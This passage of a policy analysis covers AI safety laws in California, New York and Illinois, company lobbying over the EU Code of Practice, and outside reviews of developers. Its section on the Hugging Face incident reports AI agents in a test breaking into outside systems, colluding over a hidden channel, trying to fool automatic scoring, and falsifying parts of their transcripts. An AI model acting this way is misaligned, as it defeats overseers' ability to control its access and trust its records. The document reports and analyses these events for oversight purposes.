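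The provisions that remained also had other sources. SB 1047 had already included safety protocols. Leading developers had promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and Senator Scott Wiener's office said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". Lawmakers could have written most of the final law without the report, though it is less clear that they would have. Before the report came out, Wiener had limited SB 53 to whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster, which disappointed some safety advocates, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025).

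Newsom's use of the report looks more symbolic. His main objection to SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest models. SB 53 has the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and imposes most of its duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it leaves out even more developers. Neither bill covers a small, specialised model that could help someone make a weapon. He also complained that SB 1047 did not base its duties on whether a hospital or a power company was using the model, and SB 53 does not either. The report gave him no reason to drop these objections. It advised against using computing power alone to set thresholds, and it warned that measures of company size could miss firms like China's DeepSeek, which was small but had built an influential model.

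The stated reasons for the veto therefore cannot explain why Newsom signed SB 53. The new law's lighter burden explains it better, since SB 53 does not ban unreasonably risky models, require developers to be able to shut a model down, or create an oversight board. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that the earlier bill had alarmed prominent California politicians, including Nancy Pelosi, who were nervous about antagonizing the technology companies. Anthropic supported SB 53, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed it in September.

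The governor's office also helped shape the text. Adam Billen, testifying for one of the bill's sponsors, said that the last amendments came out of negotiations with the administration and other interested parties, and that they brought the bill closer to the working group's recommendations, according to a CalMatters hearing transcript. He had a point about smaller developers, who gained some disclosure duties, but the bill no longer had the audits that the committee, citing the report, had added.

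It seems most likely that Newsom would have signed a light bill even without the report, but that the report made this one broader. He had commissioned the report himself, so he could not easily reject a bill that followed it. Wiener seems to have understood this, since he referred to the group's findings in the January placeholder, five months before the final report. Records of the negotiations between the two offices could disprove this interpretation, for instance by showing that Newsom's staff had asked for the disclosure rules before the group proposed them.

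The choice of experts could also have tilted the result. MultiState noted that Li had lobbied on SB 1047, which she opposed, and a governor who wanted lighter regulation had an obvious reason to pick her. The report offers only a general assurance that its contributors acted independently and did not speak for their institutions. The choice of reviewers and the report's content are more reassuring. The draft's reviewers included Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree about how dangerous AI is. The advice on outside evaluation also went further than SB 53's industry opponents would accept, so if companies weakened anything, it was the bill rather than the report.

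### New York and Illinois

Other states have since passed similar laws, but seem to have copied California's law more than its report. New York's legislature approved the RAISE Act in June 2025, the month the report came out, so the report could have had little effect on that version. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, its scope and main duties closely resembled SB 53's. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and requires more detailed safety frameworks. It takes effect in January 2027.

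An early version of RAISE had also required third-party evaluation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state, European and voluntary rules up to June 2026, reports that this requirement met fierce opposition and that the signed law only requires developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. California had adopted the same compromise three months earlier.

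Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, two years before California's audits would have begun. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the findings within 30 days. A developer with a weak framework could still pass every year because, as METR explains, the audit checks whether the company wrote and followed its framework, but not whether its models are safe.

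CSIS concludes that the most demanding state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do have become law. Illinois is only a partial exception, since its audits add a real burden but let each company set the standard it has to meet. The pattern suggests that legislatures will adopt a report's advice on AI risk mainly where companies have already accepted it. Such laws still have some value, because a company can't quietly abandon a promise once it is binding. The fines are modest, however. California's SB 53 caps them at $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, down from $10 million in an earlier draft.

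Congress could still override all three laws. In 2025 it considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation, and in March 2026 the White House proposed a light national framework that would replace state laws. CSIS hopes a federal law will build on what the states have tried, and Newsom has said California should align with any national standard at least as strong as its own. The California report describes how federal preemption went wrong with tobacco, when weaker federal rules overrode states' attempts to do more.

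## The EU Code of Practice and company influence on it

Unlike California, which asked experts for advice, the European Union had them write the rules. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" but gives little detail on how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies that detail. Signing it is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must show the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, that they comply in some other way, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

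The Code is a list of commitments rather than an assessment of evidence, but its drafters still had to judge which risks are serious enough to test for and who should do the testing. Those decisions could cost companies a lot of money.

### Thirteen authors and a thousand commenters

The AI Act made the European AI Office, a unit of the Commission, responsible for having a code written. The Office appointed thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. It chose them for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Bommasani was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright.

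An opening consultation drew 427 submissions. The chairs published a first draft in November 2024, a second in December and a third in March 2025. The first draft received 354 written responses and the second 336. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first online meeting, including developers, companies that build on their models, campaign groups, copyright holders and academics. They could comment at working group meetings or in writing within two weeks. The chairs also met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament.

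As "the main addressees of the Code", developers could also attend separate workshops with the chairs in every round, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page. The first took place on 23 October 2024, before there was a draft.

Consulting developers closely made sense because they know how they train and test their models, and an outsider can easily write a requirement that nobody can carry out. Article 56 of the AI Act also gives developers a special role, letting the Office invite them to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society and academics "may support the process".

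The Code was due on 2 May 2025, but the final text came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the rules it explains took effect. An AI Office official blamed the delay on requests for a longer consultation (quoted in Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*).

### What changed between the drafts

The safety chapter applies only to models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations does so. A developer has to decide in advance how much risk it will accept, test the model at set points during development and compare the results with that limit. It then releases the model, adds safeguards or stops. It also sends the AI Office a report on the model around the time of release. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) describes these steps as more prescriptive than companies' earlier voluntary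 promises. Prović works at the AI Office, but the paper does not represent the office's views.

The list of risks became narrower. The second draft separated risks that every developer had to examine, such as nuclear weapons and loss of human oversight, from a weaker category of additional risks to consider. It put large-scale illegal discrimination in the first category, but the third draft moved it to the weaker one. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the final text names four risks that need particular attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers still have to look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more freedom to conclude that a given risk is not systemic.

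Whistleblower protections also shrank. Earlier drafts contained their own provisions, but the final text only refers to an existing EU directive. Prović notes that the directive probably would not protect employees outside the EU, and most of the leading developers are American. The AI Office has since opened a confidential reporting tool that employees outside the EU can use, but it does not stop their employers from dismissing them.

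The Code kept its requirement for outside evaluation, although a non-profit representative who took part in the drafting said that companies had pushed back against it. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). These evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards. A developer can skip the evaluation if the model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or if reasonable efforts to find evaluators fail.

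The second exception could apply often, because few organisations have the skills and security to test a frontier model. Even so, the rule requires more than California's law, which only requires developers to say whether they used outside assessors.

### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter because it considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). Meta refused to sign it. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to an encyclopedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

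Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, announced the company's refusal to sign the Code in February 2025, before the chairs had finished the third draft. He objected to the version then in circulation, and Meta argued that the Code went beyond the AI Act. Meta still refused after two more rounds of changes, so the disagreement was probably about more than wording.

Companies that signed the code could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Meta continued to operate in Europe without signing, so the US government overstated the pressure when it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Still, the code is less voluntary than the label suggests, because the main alternative to signing is to persuade the regulator to accept the company's own method.

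The Commission also needed companies to sign the code. Luca Bertuzzi, who covers AI for the news service MLex, said in an interview for *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* (Jahangir, 2025) that the EU was under pressure to show that its law did not hold back innovation, and that broad support from companies was the best proof available. A company could therefore bargain with its signature while the experts were still writing the code.

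### The first use of the enforcement powers

The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking the rules on general-purpose models in the first year they applied. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

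The Office sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other set asked about security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluation. The Commission did not name the companies that received this second set, but its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

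The Commission's question about external evaluation comes close to instrumental use of the expert judgement in the Code. The Code called for outsiders to test the riskiest models, and a year later the Commission, which has the power to fine companies, was asking them about such tests. The Commission might have asked anyway after that summer's incidents with AI agents, so the Code's contribution is uncertain.

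On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. A request for information is a much milder step, though it can begin a formal investigation.

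### A scientific panel that can send an alert

The AI Act also lets scientists warn the Commission of a danger on their own initiative. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and national authorities, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Article 90 lets the panel send a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk rules. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

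Suppose several panel members read independent tests in which a new model bypasses the restrictions on its internet access, although the developer has told the AI Office that its safeguards are adequate. The panel can issue an alert containing the test results and its reasoning. After informing a board of member states, the Commission may then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model.

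The Act allows the Commission to open an investigation after an alert, but does not require it to do so or to accept the panel's view. An alert puts pressure on the Commission mainly because an official who ignored it would have trouble explaining why if the model later caused harm. The panel can still do more than the UN panel or the International AI Safety Report, neither of which has a formal way to ask a regulator to examine a particular model.

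It is unclear whether the panel has sent any alerts. News coverage attributed the Commission's interest in safety to the summer's incidents and did not mention any alert. Article 90 doesn't require anyone to publish an alert, so the Commission could receive one and do nothing without the public finding out.

### The complaint about privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, investigated the drafting while it was under way. Their report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, relied on interviews with insiders and on lobbying papers. It found that fifteen American companies were on the reported list for the developers' workshops, nearly half of the total. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources said these organisations never received the promised minutes.

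In the larger meetings, participants had to submit questions beforehand and vote for the ones they wanted answered. They could react to speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop after the third draft. According to one participant, the organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

Google, by contrast, had complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Developers were a small minority in the large meetings, but those meetings gave participants little chance to argue a point, unlike the workshops.

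Regnier rejected the campaigners' charge. All participants "had the same opportunity to engage in the process through the same channels", he told Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. But the Commission itself said that developers would attend the workshops in addition to the general meetings, which is hard to reconcile with his claim. A better defence would have been that the extra access was justified. The chairs had openly listed the workshops in the third draft among the main features of the process, and said they tried to make their work as transparent as possible.

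Google and Microsoft each sent EU governments a confidential paper asking, in identical words, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk. The third draft made this change. This is the best evidence that companies changed the text, which unequal access alone does not prove.

The chairs may have had their own reasons. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler systems can also discriminate against job applicants or people on welfare. Bengio and other authors were also already more concerned with catastrophic risks. The papers show what the companies wanted and that they coordinated, but not why the chairs agreed.

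Some of the legislators who worked on the AI Act thought the chairs had gone too far. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported that Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, and other members wrote to Virkkunen of their "grave concern". According to Eunews, they called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to use a code to narrow a law that legislators had already agreed on. In the theory of salience, credibility and legitimacy, this was a complaint about legitimacy, because the chairs could have been right about which risks matter most and still have lacked the authority to decide.

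In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more serious allegation in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They wrote that the Commission had met privately with a few leading American companies and shown the latest version of the text only to them. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official and was well placed to hear of such meetings, but the article is an opinion piece and provides no documents. If the allegation is true, these companies could respond to changes that their critics had not seen, which goes beyond ordinary consultation.

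Bertuzzi reported another private offer. In closed meetings, the Commission had suggested to developers that it would be lenient with signatories for a time, and it acknowledged this only after the press found out. The offer made the Code's commitments less demanding in practice, at least at first, without changing its wording.

Bertuzzi found that companies were the least happy with the Code of all the groups he spoke to, while civil society was "mildly happy". This suggests that companies did not capture the Code, although a company can win concessions and still complain, because complaining is useful when the regulator wants its signature. But the final text also kept the duty to bring in outside evaluators, and four risks that every signatory has to examine.

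Companies probably used their better access to weaken particular provisions, most likely the one on discrimination. The evidence doesn't show that they controlled the Code as a whole. The chairs' replies to the developers' comments could resolve much of the uncertainty about the companies' influence, especially any that explained why discrimination moved to the optional list.

### Influence before anyone starts drafting

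Companies also influence policy in less visible ways than workshops and lobbying papers. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), asking how industry might capture that policy. The table shows how many experts mentioned each of the most common channels.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
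| Agenda-setting | 15 | Influencing which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying and similar direct persuasion |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing what researchers study and conclude |
| Information management | 9 | Controlling what officials get to know |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials deferring to prestigious companies and people |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing news coverage |

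The seventeen experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. The counts show which channels the experts thought of, not how often each one works, and people who study the same subject may repeat one another's examples. The study is most useful as a list of channels to investigate.

Several of these channels can be seen in the European case. The Commission's new emphasis on competitiveness affected what the chairs could expect to get accepted, regardless of what was said in workshops. Companies also know far more about their models than officials do, which, as Bertuzzi put it, gives them "a lot of leverage in telling you what is technically possible". Officials without a testing laboratory have little basis for disputing what companies tell them.

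Academic capture matters most for independent assessments, because they rely on published studies, many of them by companies. Company funding does not make a study wrong, but it can leave some subjects unstudied, which is a bigger danger because assessors can't summarise research that was never done.

### Whether safety rules help the largest companies

Other critics fear that safety rules themselves are a form of capture. Large companies can afford lawyers, evaluators and security staff, but start-ups may not be able to. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that legislators who hurry to protect people from AI may expose them to capture instead. AI changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials who know they lack expertise turn to those companies for it.

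The last part of this argument is persuasive, and the consultation on the Code is a fair example. But turning to companies for expertise could just as easily produce rules that are too weak as rules that keep out competitors. In Brussels, the largest companies put their effort into weakening the Code. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central government regulator for other reasons, also observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules that shut out rivals.

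Bengio and his fellow chairs dealt with part of the problem in the third draft. Under its principles, measures should take account of a company's size, and smaller companies should have simpler ways to comply. The chairs also assumed that the safety chapter would apply to only a few developers, but the threshold may cover more than they intended. Prović reports that the drafters had 5 to 15 companies in mind, while about 33 models were already above 10²⁵ calculations in July 2025.

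A new company that trains a model of that size must already have substantial funding, since the computing power alone is very expensive. Having to find an outside evaluator with the right clearance is more of a problem for a medium-sized developer that can only just afford the training. The exception for failed searches helps such a company, but it also gives large developers a way to avoid scrutiny.

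In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) instead accuse companies of using "AI safety" to resist regulatory oversight. Both accusations can be true, of different companies or of one company at different times. The first is a reason for lighter rules and the second for stricter ones.

### Safeguards and how well they have worked

**Disclosure of interests.** The Commission checked the chairs for financial interests, but the organisations it hired to support them had ties to developers. These were the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies. According to insiders, they prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Wavestone had helped Microsoft introduce its AI assistant to French companies and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells AI services, and Google, Meta and Microsoft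 were paying members of the think tank.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained about the two consultancies to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. But whoever summarises hundreds of comments for thirteen busy authors can affect which comments they notice.

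The Commission had asked bidders whether they had a conflict of interest, but outsiders could not see their answers. Campaigners had to piece the ties together, partly from the companies' own announcements. Public disclosure would have spared them this work, though it might not have changed the choice of contractor. In 2026 the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as its AI envoy, although it was well known that he chaired the supervisory board of Siemens. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September after campaigners objected, according to Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026), in *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*.

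The AI Act sets stricter conflict-of-interest rules for its scientific panel than for the Code's contractors. Members must be independent of developers, and their declarations of interests are public.

The chairs published each draft, so anyone could see that discrimination had moved to the optional list, but it took leaked papers to connect the change to Google and Microsoft. A requirement to publish lobbying papers would have let others see the connection in time to respond. The German parliament's lobby register already publishes some papers of this kind. One of them, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, discusses the second draft and warns of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules".

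Publishing drafts does not give everyone equal influence, however. In the United States, federal agencies have long had to publish draft rules and take comments. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 such rules and found that only business commenters influenced the final rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which studies public comments as a source of evidence for regulators, cites their work.

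Part of the explanation may be the volume of feedback companies can produce. A company can pay a team to answer every clause of a long draft, while civil society groups often had one or two people following the whole Code. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has described how excess information can itself become a means of controlling regulators. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that even some who praised the open process found its speed and technical demands a barrier.

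No company held one of the thirteen seats, which may be why the duty to get outside evaluation stayed in the code. A developer could argue against the duty in a workshop but could not block it. Keeping companies out of the seats did little to limit their access, which they got through the workshops and, if Nemitz and Oueslati are right, through private meetings. No parallel code was written with companies in those seats, so it is impossible to say how much difference their exclusion made.

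Giving critics a workshop in every round and sending everyone the minutes would have addressed the access problem at little cost, but the chairs would still have depended just as much on what developers told them about their own models. The Commission is trying to reduce that dependence by building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It will need staff to run these environments, and by July 2025 it had been trying for almost a year to find a manager for its AI safety unit.

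## Outside investigations and public grades of AI developers

Regulators depend on developers for much of what they know about frontier models. Outside experts can reduce that dependence by examining a developer's records from inside the company, if it lets them. They can also grade the developer on public information without its permission, but they then see little beyond what it has chosen to publish. OpenAI underwent both kinds of review in the summer of 2026.

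### An investigation on the company's terms

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face's systems. The UN panel's first brief dealt with this incident. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. The groups published a joint report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own. The joint report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

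The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms they worked under.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions about events between 26 June and 13 July |
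| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, 1.2 million entries from a channel the agents used to communicate, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Not available | The model mainly responsible, and direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Payment | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the broad scope and terms |

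Six of the questions were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they hid their actions or worked together. OpenAI added a seventh about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators did not examine how that behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

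METR had earlier wanted investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's countermeasures dealt with the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It accepted that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation, the kind it later carried out at OpenAI, could give the public basic facts sooner.

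The evidence improved as the work went on. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps in two drafts of their report, and each time OpenAI invited them back. On the last visit it gave them almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the communication channel. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the channel's activity. That coverage made it much harder for OpenAI to steer the findings by choosing the evidence, at least within the agreed dates.

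The three investigators could not read that much material in six days, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators warn that the model made errors, that its summaries often favoured the agents whose transcripts it was reading, and that it might have misled them without their noticing. They checked what they could by hand.

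OpenAI's right to remove information is a bigger problem for the report's independence. In ordinary consultation the writers make the final decision about what to publish, but here OpenAI made that decision for anything that was not already public. It limited the investigators to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company contained more than a hundred. The investigators could still state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the text acknowledging it, and they say it had not.

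They also changed the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. In a footnote, they explain that METR needs good working relationships with developers, and that they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. These concerns affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. This disclosure is unusually frank, and it is a good reason to trust the report's facts more than its tone.

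A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticized OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. METR and Redwood, which investigated at OpenAI's invitation, lacked the board's legal powers. They still thought OpenAI had set an excellent precedent by letting outsiders in early and sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts.

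### Where the investigators and OpenAI differed

Both accounts describe badly designed tasks as a major cause. Many tasks in the test were impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

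The two accounts differ more on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes agents' attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI describes this behaviour too, so the disagreement is partly one of emphasis, but it affects the remedy. Blocking internet access removes most of the danger if agents are only looking for answers, but if they are trying to deceive whatever checks their work, the developer also needs records that they cannot alter. Agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, though the investigators found only small-scale trials of this. OpenAI does not include falsifying records among the four patterns of misbehaviour it lists as behind the incident.

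OpenAI also wrote about matters that the investigators had agreed not to cover, including the most embarrassing fact about its management. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. Axios put this in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

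METR and Redwood did not check OpenAI's most reassuring claims. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, and that the safeguards in its public products can make agents over a hundred times less likely to attack computer systems in this test. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

Another LessWrong post, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, complains that OpenAI's technical report quotes almost none of the agents' reasoning and treats the problem as mostly prosaic. OpenAI's accompanying blog post does quote some of the reasoning and calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators used the same phrase in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and added that the incident might be the last warning shot.

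### What OpenAI changed

By 26 August OpenAI had announced a long list of changes. It attributed them to several causes, including Astra, a more capable model it was preparing to release.

| Change | How OpenAI explains it |
|---|---|
| Quarantined the model mainly responsible | Response to the breach |
| Paused one kind of training for its latest models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold | Time to secure its research systems and gather evidence that the models behave as intended |
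| More isolated test environments, with tighter control of internet access and model weights | The breach and, separately, Astra |
| Automated monitoring of the reasoning of its strongest models whenever they use tools in training or tests | The breach and, separately, Astra; many training runs already had such monitoring |
| Staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | Strengthening an incident plan that already existed |
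| Training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions | Speeding up work already under way |

OpenAI credits none of these changes to METR and Redwood. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says only that their assessment "informed its own analysis". The investigators gave the company two earlier versions of their report in August, so their findings could have affected some decisions before publication. The plan to train agents to distrust one another's instructions is the most likely example, because the investigators described in detail how agents recruited others. But OpenAI's researchers had the same transcripts and could have come up with the plan on their own.

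The breach itself explains most of the listed changes. OpenAI had announced the training pause before either report came out, and the investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's fixes. Dated records of who proposed each change would show whether the outside work directly led to any of them.

### From one visit to embedded evaluators

Members of Congress opened inquiries into the breach. Congress can compel a company to hand over documents, which METR and Redwood could not do. It is unclear how much the investigators' report contributed to the inquiries, since OpenAI's admission in July of its part in the attack was reason enough to open them. In October, the Trump administration's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Officials would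 then learn of the next breach sooner, but independent scientists would not gain access to the evidence.

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer on an ongoing basis. This could fix a weakness of the summer's investigation, which began about two months after OpenAI's staff saw the first signs of trouble. An evaluator already there in May might have asked what the agents' messages to one another meant. METR and Redwood had shown that a developer could let critics study a serious failure and publish the result. That may have made the pledges easier to make, but there is no public evidence that the report prompted the pledges.

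By December OpenAI had partly carried out its pledge. It had announced an arrangement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called "somewhat embedded evaluators" in *AI #195* in November. Two weeks later, he wrote in *AI #197* that OpenAI was allowing "at least some form" of them. He also described a second essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which calls for new laws and lists steps the company has taken on its own. It is unclear whether embedded evaluators are already working at Anthropic.

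The value of either pledge depends on the same terms that mattered in August. An evaluator who can examine models during training, choose the questions and publish without the company's approval could give outsiders new information. One who sees only finished models and needs permission to publish would add little to the testing that companies already arrange. It also matters whether the company can end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding.

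### When a government blocks access

Outside testers sometimes need more than a developer's consent, as Britain's AISI found in autumn 2026. AISI tests new models before their release. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Bloomberg reported in September that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until American authorities judged them secure. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing its new Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

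The administration reversed its decision in October. The Telegraph reported the reversal on the 11th, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced it in a speech the next day. He had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles for getting ministers and technology executives talking.

News reports disagree on whether Washington had banned the companies from sharing models or asked them not to. If it was only a request, the episode is more worrying, because Anthropic withheld its model without being required to. Asked whether the new agreement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

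AISI has more money than any other government agency that does this work, and a minister to argue for it. A small research group would have more trouble getting such a decision reversed. Embedded evaluators, particularly foreign ones, could face the same problem, since a government that can keep a model from AISI can probably keep it from them too. Only a law that gave evaluators a right of access would protect them from both a reluctant company and a change of policy. Illinois has gone partway by requiring annual audits of large developers.

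### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does not depend on access. The institute has graded developers since November 2024 and published the index's fourth edition in July 2026. Its staff collect evidence on 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, whistleblower protection and military use. They draw on company documents, published research, news reports and standard safety test results. They also send each company a 35-question survey and publish the answers in full.

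Seven outside experts then grade the companies in six domains, though not every expert grades every domain. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. If three experts give a company's safety framework a B, a C+ and a C, worth 3.0, 2.3 and 2.0 points, the company's score for that domain is the average, 2.43. The average of its six domain scores determines its overall grade.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score in July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
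|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

Small differences between these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because its score was 0.02 points too low, and it is still listed as a C+ in one sentence of the institute's report. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is much larger. Each of the nine companies got its lowest grade, or tied its lowest, in existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very powerful AI under control. The best grade in that category was a D+.

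Five of the nine companies answered the survey. A year earlier, three of seven did, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since started answering, and xAI has stopped.

Public evidence can leave out the most important facts. When the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, some OpenAI staff already knew that agents were getting around internal controls. The institute's reviewers, who could not have known this, gave OpenAI the highest score for risk assessment. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say or always tell poor practice from poor disclosure. But its staff could assess nine companies from North America, Europe and Asia without asking their permission, whereas METR and Redwood could study only the one that invited them.

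### Whether the grades changed anything

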